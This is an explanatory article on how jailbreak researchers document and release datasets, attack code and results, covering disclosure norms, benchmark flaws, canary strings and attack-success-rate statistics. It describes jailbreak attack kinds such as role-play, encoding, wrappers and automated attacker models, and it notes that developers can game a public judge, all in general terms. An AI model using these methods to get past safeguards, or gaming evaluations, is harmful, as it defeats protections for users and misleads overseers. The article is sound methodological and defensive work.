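# Releasing jailbreak datasets and attack code: documentation standards and publication norms in AI safety research

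## What a jailbreak study produces and why its release is disputed

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of building inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. Researchers who study jailbreaks write collections of test requests, build software that attacks models automatically, and report how often the attacks work. Developers use the results to repair their models, and other organisations use them to decide which models to trust. The same material can also help someone who wants the blocked answers. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of each study to publish, from the full set of prompts and code to only a general description. They disagree about how much is right, and people who study flaws in ordinary software had much the same argument long before.

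### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model that has only had its initial training, on huge quantities of text, will continue almost any prompt, including a request for instructions to commit a crime. Developers then train it to refuse such requests, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters reward refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them. In adversarial training, developers then build attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. Many also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the request, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes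 the Claude models, describes combining several such layers because each sometimes fails.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, explains that a model learns an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. Better training data sharpens the boundary, but some requests will always fall on the wrong side of it, and a jailbreak is a way of finding them. To fix a failure, developers generally need specific examples of it to train against. One crowd-sourced project cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Release is a hard question in large part because the prompts that break a model can also be used to repair it.

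### From a cake recipe to a score

Suppose a bakery puts a chat model on its website and tells it never to reveal the recipe for its lemon cake. A researcher asks for the recipe in plain words, and the model refuses. That request is the *seed prompt*.

The researcher now applies an attack, which rewrites the seed prompt or wraps it in other text, and this time the model answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists role-play and encoding among the general kinds of attack. The resulting prompt is the *attack prompt*, and software that generates such prompts automatically is *attack code*.

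Jailbroken models' answers vary in how much they reveal. A model asked for a cake recipe might give every ingredient, quantity and oven temperature, or it might say only that the cake contains lemons. Neither response is a refusal, but only the first gives the recipe away, so a study needs a *judge* to tell them apart. The judge can be a person, another model or a fixed rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's classifiers, used models to write a checklist of what a full answer would contain and to count how many items each response covered. The study counted a response as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. If the unguarded model's cake recipe covered ten items, a jailbroken model's recipe would count as harmful if it covered at least five.

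Jailbreaks often make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

A real study repeats this process over many seed prompts and reports an *attack success rate*. With twenty secret recipes and five tries at each, the researcher could report this rate as either the share of the hundred tries that worked or the share of the twenty recipes that leaked at least once. The second figure is never lower than the first and is often much higher.

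A jailbreak is narrow if it works on only one prohibited request and *universal* if it works on most of them. Definitions of "universal" vary slightly. Cunningham and colleagues require the attack to succeed on most of the target questions within one domain, such as chemical and biological weapons. CNAS requires the same added text to work across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Under either definition, universal jailbreaks are the most awkward to publish because readers can use them for requests the researchers never tested.

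### The artefacts

By the end, the bakery study has left behind seven kinds of material, or *artefacts*.

| Artefact | What a reader can check with it | What a misuser could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | Whether the requests are varied and really deserve refusal | Borrow ideas for requests; train a model on these exact requests to flatter its score |
| Attack prompts | Whether the reported attacks work, and whether they still work on newer models | Copy them and send them |
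| Attack code | Whether the method itself produces the result, beyond a few lucky examples | Generate new attack prompts for other requests, in bulk |
| Model outputs | Whether the judge scored the responses correctly | Read the harmful content directly, with no need to attack anything |
| Judge | Whether a high score corresponds to real harm; how other attacks score by the same standard | Adjust attacks, or a model's answers, until the score comes out as desired |
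| Logs | Which model version and settings the researchers used, when, and how many attempts failed | Find the weakest models and settings; recover any prompts the logs contain |
| Write-up | Whether the reasoning and statistics hold | Learn which general kinds of attack are worth trying |

Seed prompts can look alarming on the page, but they probably matter least to an attacker. Anyone can think of asking for the lemon cake. An attack prompt is worth more, and attack code more again, because it also covers recipes that the researcher never asked about. (If the attack prompt follows a reusable template, the difference between the two shrinks.)

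Whether to release the models' outputs is harder to decide. Maple and colleagues tested eight models and found that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Those models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. Readers would need the responses as well as the percentages to start to work out which. But when the seed prompts concern weapons and the attack succeeds, the responses may be the most dangerous part of the study.

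Releasing a model that acts as a judge carries a different risk, because the misuser may be a reputable company. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can optimise against a public judge and raise their scores without making their models any safer. But they also found that judge models tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, which gives outsiders a good reason to want to inspect them. As a compromise, they published the scoring rubric and the measured error rates but withheld the judge's prompts and decision thresholds.

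The useful quantity in all these cases is *uplift*, meaning what an attacker can do with the released material that they could not do as easily without it. Maple and colleagues ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also treat every decision to publish as irreversible. Once strangers have copied a file, nobody can take it back. A researcher who withholds something can still release it later, but loses the checking and repair work others would have done in the meantime.

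### What software security did about it

In November 1988 a self-spreading program, now known as the Morris worm, disabled large parts of the early internet. According to FIRST, an association of computer emergency teams, responders worked in isolation, duplicated much work and came up with conflicting solutions. Officials recommended a permanent team for such emergencies, and Communications of the ACM reports that the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded on 14 November at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which takes reports of software flaws and brings together the people who need to fix them.

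That left open what the finder of a flaw should tell the public, and when. One camp, which gathered around the Bugtraq mailing list, favoured *full disclosure*, which meant publishing everything at once, possibly including working attack code. Bassill's *Vulnerability disclosure* sets out the case as it stood in 2000, which was that vendors would not repair their products unless forced to, and that users could not defend themselves against a flaw they had never heard of. The obvious drawback is that attackers also read the mailing list.

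CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the alternatives. Under *no disclosure*, everything stays private, which vendors sometimes prefer. Under *limited disclosure*, the finder announces the flaw but withholds technical details, such as the "proof of concept" (a working example of the attack), to allow time for a repair. In a jailbreak study, the closest equivalent is the attack prompt. Under *coordinated disclosure*, which CERT/CC favours, the finder tells the vendor privately, the two negotiate a date, and they publish together, typically without the full details. The delay before publication is called an *embargo* and usually lasts a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. If the parties cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish everything anyway, which gives the vendor some reason to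 keep negotiating.

"Responsible disclosure" is a more ambiguous phrase. CERT/CC uses it to mean that the finder sets the deadline and expects the vendor to adapt to it. Maple and colleagues use it mostly for their decisions about which benchmark materials to withhold. Two AI researchers who both say they practise responsible disclosure may therefore have done quite different things.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

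Engineers often can't patch a jailbreak as they would a typical software bug, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes this to machine-learning models being shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes flaws harder to pin down. Fixing a jailbreak usually requires more training or a better classifier, and the fix can have side effects. When Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model, the classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

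How much this matters for disclosure is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two AI safety researchers, quote and reject Google's view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might block the reported attack within days and still have the underlying weakness years later. But an embargo needs an end date, and "when it is fixed" is much vaguer for a model than for a web browser. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating when no near-term remedy exists.

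A jailbreak can also work on models that different companies trained separately, while some software bugs affect several companies because their products share a component. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that the likelihood of transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the original model and how similarly the two models represent their inputs. A finder who tells only one developer may therefore leave several others exposed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared flaw-reporting system, observe that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company. In 2025, Britain's cyber security and AI security agencies still considered how to handle transferable attacks a research question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC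 Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

However, the same attack does not work equally well on every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions by FAR.AI, the research organisation that Gleave leads. The estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. The same publication could therefore be a much more serious matter for one company than for another.

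Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download the numerical parameters that make the model work. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot recall the old copies or make people update. Some users of ordinary software never install patches either, but here an attacker can choose to keep the vulnerable copy, so waiting for a fix protects much less. Maple and colleagues therefore see more danger in publishing attacks that work on open-weight models. However, people who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards by retraining the model, after which they have little need of a published jailbreak. Releasing one may therefore help attackers less than it seems to, at least those with the skill to retrain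 a model.

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in three ways. Some would publish prompts and code openly so that anyone can repeat the work and build defences on it. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, an open benchmark, makes this a condition of submission. They would instead publish methods and overall results but share exact prompts, templates and code only with auditors and trusted researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to tell developers about a jailbreak first, then describe it publicly in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed delay has ended.

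## Documenting a jailbreak dataset

Whichever of these policies a researcher follows, the people who receive the dataset need to know what is in it. Suppose the bakery researcher hands over a spreadsheet of twenty requests and nothing else. A colleague can't tell who decided that each request deserved a refusal, whether the researcher invented the requests or copied them from real customers, or whether anyone may pass the file on. Gaps like these seem to be common. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code repositories of 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks and related problems, and found that only two of them (6%) included ethical considerations. Some repositories displayed harmful content without warning.

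### Datasheets and Croissant

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for machine-learning data. A dataset's creators answer questions in prose about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read most of the questions before collecting any data, when an awkward answer can still change the plan. They oppose automating the process because its main purpose is to make creators think.

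Prose is hard for software to search, though. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, object that such documentation has no standard structure and doesn't connect to the tools people use to find and load data. They built on Croissant, a format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, creator and publication date, among other things, and recommends a version number and a language. An extension, defined in MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), adds "responsible AI" fields for details such as how people collected and labelled the data, what its limitations are and who will maintain it.

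Neither system is specific to jailbreaks, and each has gaps.

| What to record | Why it matters | Datasheet | Croissant with responsible-AI fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompts that suit one test may mislead in another | Yes | Yes |
| Sources | Errors and licence terms travel with borrowed prompts | Yes | Yes, down to single values |
| How people or models wrote or collected the prompts | Invented requests may differ from real ones | Yes | Yes |
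| Harm categories | A good average can hide one bad subject | Only a general question about labels | Only a general label type |
| Duplicates | Repeats give one request extra weight | Yes | No separate field |
| Languages | A model may refuse in English and comply in Hindi | No direct question | Yes |
| Labelling | Readers need to know who or what decided | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between labellers | Low agreement means other labellers might have decided differently | Only a general question about checking | Yes, as free text |
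| Personal data | Prompts may name people or contain users' messages | Yes, in detail | Yes, mostly for traits such as age and gender |
| Licence | Others need permission to copy | Yes | Yes, compulsory |
| Permitted uses | The same prompts can train a model to refuse or to comply | Yes | Yes, and software can read them |
| Version history | Scores are comparable only on the same version | Yes | Yes |
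| Contact | Somebody has to receive corrections | Yes | Creator and maintainers, but no separate contact field |
| Takedown procedure | Authors and people named in prompts may object | Only for people who withdraw consent | No separate field |

The biggest omission in both documentation standards is misuse by an attacker. Datasheets for Datasets asks whether the data might offend or frighten someone who looks at it, and whether there are tasks nobody should use it for, but not how much it would help an attacker. Croissant has a free-text field for social impact where an author could discuss this, but an author could also fill in the whole form without considering whether the attack prompts still work on current models.

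Croissant is better at tracking versions. Its files can include a *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which in practice changes whenever the contents do. Two laboratories that report different scores on what is nominally the same dataset can compare checksums to see whether their copies match. Croissant can also record permitted uses in a machine-readable form, so that a program could check for a condition such as "non-commercial use only" before downloading the data.

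Most of the responsible-AI fields, however, hold ordinary text. Software can find the entry for limitations but can't easily tell whether the author has been honest about them. Hosting sites generate the core fields automatically and leave authors to add the rest, according to NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference that requires both kinds of field. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but this count is weak evidence of how many authors have described their data's limitations.

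### A prompt bank made from four others

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) is a fairly thorough example of documentation and shows some of the ways it can go wrong. Young and Moody wanted to measure how often models refuse to write malicious software, but existing datasets mixed requests for working programs with requests for explanations. A model that refused to write malware but explained it freely could therefore get the same score as one that did the reverse.

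The dataset began as 17,175 prompts from four public datasets. Removing exact duplicates and unsuitable material left 3,133. Five models from different companies then labelled each prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and the majority label was used. After a final quality check, 1,554 requests for code remained, all of them seed prompts.

To measure how far the five models agreed, Young and Moody used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which allows for luck:

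κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of label pairs that match, where a pair means two models' labels for the same prompt. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how common each label is overall. If the two labels were equally common, half the pairs would match by chance, and a 94% match rate would give a score of (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.88. The actual score was 0.876.

On the prompts from one source, RMCBench, kappa was about zero even though the models agreed on almost all of them. Nearly every label there was "code", so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) was close to 1 and the models could hardly exceed it. Documentation should therefore report raw agreement as well as kappa.

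The headline figure may make the labels look slightly more reliable than they are. Young and Moody calculated it from the 2,488 prompts for which all five models gave a usable label, leaving out 645 for which at least one did not. If models fail more often on ambiguous prompts, including the missing prompts would have lowered the figure. The paper also reports that every prompt got at least three votes for its label, but its breakdown of the votes includes some winning labels with only two. Each record includes a vote count, so users can find and drop the doubtful cases.

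Agreement on these labels also doesn't establish that the requests are harmful. The models labeled only whether a prompt asked for code, so a request for a harmless program would count too. The bank relies on the four original datasets to establish harm and keeps their categories, which are not fully consistent. For example, "Network Attacks" (138 prompts) and "Network attacks" (75 prompts) are separate categories because they come from different sources. Young and Moody acknowledge that no people checked the labels.

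The licences took more work. Two of the sources, CySecBench and AdvBench, have the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The other two, RMCBench and MalwareBench, had no explicit licence, and they supplied 793 of the 1,554 prompts, just over half. A missing licence doesn't make something free to copy. By default, the author keeps the copyright and other people have no general permission. Young and Moody include these prompts on the argument that research use is fair use, and they back this up with two commitments:

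- They notify the maintainers of all four sources and allow fourteen days for review before they give anyone access.
- If an original author asks them to remove prompts, they reply within five business days and delete the text within thirty. They keep the labels and identification numbers, so that other researchers can still check the published results.

The notice period probably matters more than the takedown, which can only stop new downloads.

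Under the release plan, the labels, vote counts and classification code are open to everyone, while the prompt text goes only to researchers who apply for it. Permitted uses are measuring refusals, training models to refuse, and studying what happens inside a model when it refuses. Young and Moody rule out training a model to produce more malicious code. However, every prompt comes from an already published dataset. Someone whose application fails can look for the same text at its source, so the restriction withholds little beyond the convenience of having the prompts sorted in one file.

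A dataset can avoid redistributing text by publishing only identification numbers and labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content-moderation models, does this for about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks. Users fetch the text from each original benchmark under that benchmark's own terms, which range from the MIT licence to a formal application. This respects every licence and also works for benchmarks that have none. If a benchmark disappears or changes its numbering, however, part of the test becomes unusable. A malicious-code bank built this way would have needed no fair-use argument, but it would have been more vulnerable to such losses.

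### What borrowed prompts bring with them

Building on older datasets has become normal. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Fifteen of the 144 had no licence, so the problem Young and Moody faced is likely to come up again.

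About half of the datasets consisted of prompts written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 were generated entirely by language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Prompts from a single model are probably phrased in similar ways, and a dataset of them probably tests a narrower range of requests than its size suggests. Readers can only suspect this problem if the documentation names the model.

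AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests that researchers released in 2023 with a study of automated attacks. Many later benchmarks draw on it, so its faults can spread to them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set. They scored every pair of prompts for similarity and counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicates.

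No particular threshold is standard, so they ran the same test on equal-sized samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far less duplication than AdvBench. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the problems in its mathematics sample.

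Duplicates distort an attack success rate. Suppose eleven of the bakery's twenty requests ask for the lemon cake in slightly different words, and the other nine each ask for a different recipe. A model that leaks only the lemon cake recipe would score 55%, although it leaked just one of the ten recipes. A model that leaks every recipe except the lemon cake would look safer at 45%, although it leaked nine. Dataset creators can correct for this by grouping near-copies and reporting results by group, or they can at least report how many near-copies there are.

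Removing exact copies isn't enough. Young and Moody did that, and all 520 AdvBench prompts passed their first filter. They kept 129 of these in the final bank, probably with some near-copies among them. (They also knowingly kept three exact duplicates from RMCBench, so that the entries would still match the original, and said so.)

Golchin and Wetter also criticize the wording of both datasets, which rely heavily on phrases that make bad intentions explicit, such as "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely state their intentions so openly.

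How much blunt wording matters depends on what the dataset is for. In a study of attacks, the attack disguises the seed prompt, so blunt wording is quite useful because nobody can dispute that the model should have refused. But if a developer sends the plain prompts to a model and reports that it refused nearly all of them, the result may show mainly that the model recognises alarming words. This is a good reason to state the dataset's purpose precisely, since "for evaluating safety" would cover both uses and only the first is sound.

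### Translation and local detail

Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 were in English only. Translating them would help, but the documentation should say that they are translations. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which built test prompts in up to 60 languages, compared generic requests with otherwise identical ones that mention real local groups, institutions and events. The two kinds jailbroke models about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful requests that worked in either form worked in both. A dataset of translations would therefore miss many failures, even if its overall success rate looked about right.

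Harm labels may also be inaccurate for prompts derived from other prompts. The study labeled each English prompt and applied the same label to every version derived from it. It acknowledges that a regional slur or the name of a local extremist group can make a version more severe than its label suggests. Documentation should distinguish labels assigned directly to a prompt from labels copied from its English original.

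### Keeping requests, attacks and answers apart

A jailbreak dataset may contain seed prompts, attack prompts and the harmful outputs they produced. Putting all of these in one table is usually a mistake. Each record should be labeled as a seed prompt, attack prompt or output, and each attack prompt and output should include the ID of its seed prompt.

Including the plain version of each request makes it possible to tell what the attack contributed. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested requests with and without ten jailbreak "wrappers", or surrounding texts. The wrappers raised the success rate per attempt for two of the models but gave no clear gain for two others. MalwareBench contains 3,520 prompts, most of them rewritten to get past safeguards. Access to the 320 plain requests behind these also helped Young and Moody, who used the plain requests because the rewriting would have confounded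 their comparison.

The label "harmful" also means different things in different parts of the dataset. On a seed prompt, it means a model should refuse, while on an output it means a model did not refuse. A developer training a model to refuse needs to pair harmful requests with safe answers, and someone who misreads a mixed file could end up training the model on the harmful answers instead.

The link to the seed prompt also helps when splitting the data into training and test sets. All versions of a seed prompt should go in the same set. If one version of the lemon cake request is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model will be tested on a request it has already been trained on in another form.

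Separate files also let researchers set different release rules for each part of the dataset. A researcher might publish the seed prompts, share the attack prompts with people who apply for them, and keep the most dangerous outputs private. If everything is in a single file, the whole file has to be restricted as tightly as its most dangerous row.

### Marker strings

A test loses much of its value once a model has trained on the questions. Developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web, so a public dataset can be included by accident. The model may then refuse those exact requests but still be easy to fool with similar ones.

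A *marker string*, or canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that researchers put in their test files and nowhere else. Developers can search their training text for the string and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can later use it as a rough check, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on the dataset or on something that quoted it. A model's failure to complete the string proves little, since models don't memorise all their training text.

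The string works only if developers look for it and anyone who copies the prompts into a new dataset keeps it. Researchers often reuse prompts, so the risk of losing the string in copying is a serious weakness. Putting it in every record, rather than only in the introductory notes, makes it harder to lose by accident. Prompts intended for training should not include the string, because developers would then filter them out.

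### Material that is illegal to hold

Child sexual abuse material needs its own rule because merely possessing it is a crime in many countries, and the usual precautions all leave someone with a copy. A researcher who withholds dangerous outputs from publication still has them on disk, and one who shares them only with approved colleagues makes more copies.

Longpre and colleagues class such cases as *strict liability*, a legal term for offences that don't depend on intent. They warn that even sending the material to a developer as evidence of a flaw may be illegal. Few of the twelve reporting systems they compared gave any guidance on this. The first step of their own reporting form includes a question about such material, and anyone who answers yes is referred to the appropriate authorities instead of submitting the report through the form.

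A dataset needs a similar exception. Researchers should not produce such material to test a safeguard, and the documentation should say that they excluded it and what to do if any is found. A thirty-day takedown would be much too slow, and the maintainers cannot keep an old version for reproducibility, as they normally should. Someone who finds the material should contact the responsible authority and should not email the file to the maintainers. The law varies between countries, including on written descriptions and computer-generated images, so researchers who expect their work to be even loosely related to the subject need legal advice before they start collecting prompts.

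## Documenting attack code and reporting results

A well-documented dataset shows readers what the researchers asked, but not how they got their answers or which answers they counted as harmful. If the bakery researcher announces that a new attack "works 80% of the time", the figure means little unless readers know how many tries each recipe got and what the judge counted as a leak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed jailbreak studies and found that their definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous. Researchers also often leave the calculation out of the code they release.

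### The settings behind a result

A write-up should start with the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can access and is trying to achieve. A customer who can only type into the bakery's website is a weaker attacker than one who can edit the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and someone who has downloaded the model can do more than either. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that the threat model also include a definition of success and the wider population of requests that the test prompts represent. They examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in an earlier benchmark and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on prompts like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

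The record should include the exact model version and the date of testing, because companies that run a model on their own servers can change it without notice while keeping its name. It should also include how the model was accessed, because a company's app may have filters that its API lacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out proprietary models because they change often and because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text.

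Small details of the setup can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on the same model under several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate was 47% without a system prompt and ranged from 71% to 85% with one, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's parameters.

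The record should also include the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. The best known is *temperature*. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values its answers vary more. Most robustness studies test at zero, according to Beyer and colleagues, although chat services generally don't use that setting.

Researchers should also record how many attempts they allowed, what made them stop early, and how they handled failed calls. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counted both errors and provider blocks as refusals. That seems reasonable for blocks, but counting network faults as refusals can make a model look safer than it is.

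The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one optimisation attack, at its default settings, runs the target model forward 256,000 times to prepare a prompt and then asks for a single answer. Another attack uses up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from a helper model, or roughly 60,000 forward runs. The first attack therefore needs more than four times as many forward runs, even though it asks the target for only one answer.

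The log should also record failures, including the attacker's. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), one AI model attacked three others in conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacking model refused three times to write an attack, each time in a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than intended and may appear more resistant than it is. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the time when used as the attacker.

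Finally, the record should list what the researchers withheld and why, since readers can't otherwise tell whether an omission was deliberate. Owiredu-Ashley released the code, conversation logs, scores and judges' written reasons, but withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five objectives. The stated reason is that exact wording could help attackers, whereas the general approaches were already public. This is a little odd, because the listed releases also include the attacking model, which can write new prompts. Each log entry also normally contains the attack prompt, so anyone who publishes logs but withholds prompts has to delete that field and check that the target's replies don't repeat it.

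### Testing the software with harmless requests

A repository can leave out all harmful content and still let people check that the software works, because most of the code, from loading a request to writing the log, runs the same way whether or not the request is harmful.

The simplest test replaces the real model with a short program that returns prepared replies, such as a refusal, a full cake recipe, half a recipe, an empty message and an error. The repository lists the score each reply should get, so anyone who installs the software can check within seconds whether it still produces those scores. The attack can also be replaced with a program that returns the request unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the unaltered request as a special case of an attack, and researchers need to run it anyway as a baseline.

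A fuller test uses a small live model whose system prompt forbids it from revealing the lemon cake recipe. This catches faults that prepared replies would miss, such as errors in how the software formats a conversation for that model.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the published success rate is right. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a precise but useless definition of harm with a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus". That rule would work well for testing software, since nobody could dispute the score, but it has nothing to do with safety. Similarly, a model that reveals a cake recipe it was told to withhold has disobeyed its system prompt, whereas its refusal to help with weapons comes from training and perhaps from separate classifiers. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, are a somewhat better substitute because they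 can trigger the real safeguards.

Attack code released with harmless example requests, such as one about cake, can still be misused, since a user can often substitute a harmful request by editing one file. A researcher who wants to withhold the attack can publish the rest of the code with a placeholder that leaves requests unchanged where the attack would go.

### Success per attempt and per seed prompt

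Researchers can report an attack success rate *per attempt* or *per seed prompt*, where one harmful response is enough for a seed prompt to count. If every attempt on a seed prompt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose each independent try at the lemon cake recipe has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of twenty tries works is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher could therefore report a success rate of either 5% or 64% for the same attack on the same model.

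The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. If a 5% average arises because one recipe in twenty leaks every time and the other nineteen never leak, trying each recipe twenty times still gives a per-seed rate of only 5%. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the log shows the results for each seed prompt.

Comparing one attack's success rate over many tries with another's rate on a single try can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each request for its own attack and kept the one that looked most harmful, but drew only one for the rival. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical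 trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for another.

Sometimes repetition does most of the work. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, 50 times each at a high temperature. By their judge's count, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. (The comparison is rough because the judges differed. The requests also came from the benchmark with the doubtful political prompts, which probably raised the figure.)

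Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B. The model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the strictest of their three judges. The figure was about 42% in an informal reading of the answers. An attack that gets 100 attempts should therefore have to succeed more often than the plain request does with 100 attempts.

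Nguyen and colleagues also show that changing how many attempts each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, while one that uses a fictional scenario scored 32%. They then gave the fictional attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The fictional attack then scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%.

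Trying several versions of an attack is another way to get more attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of an encoding attack on the model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the 100 requests and the average setting on 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. The best score therefore greatly overstates how well the attack typically works, but understates what an attacker who tries every setting could achieve. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want papers to report the rate for every setting tested, the share of requests that at least one setting broke, and the gap between the best and average rates as a fraction of the best. Here that fraction is (81 − 16) / 81, or 0.80. A value near zero would mean the settings all worked about equally well.

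### Small samples

Suppose an attack succeeds on 6 of 24 seed prompts, the number that Maple and colleagues used for each category of harm in the MLCommons benchmark. The observed rate is 25%, but a different 24 prompts of the same kind might have given a different result. A *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

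Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seed prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 24, the interval is (0.330 ± 0.191) / 1.160, or roughly 12% to 45%. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

A simpler textbook formula leaves out the terms with z², and it is very inaccurate when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of the 24 prompts succeeded, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the researcher had proved the model perfectly safe. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to about 14%.

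Larger samples reduce uncertainty, but slowly. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts still leave a range of about 42% to 58%, and they note that few papers report any range. In ADVERSA, 4 of 15 conversations (27%) ended in a jailbreak, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 52%. Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of five conversations, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one each. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating these differences as stable properties of the models.

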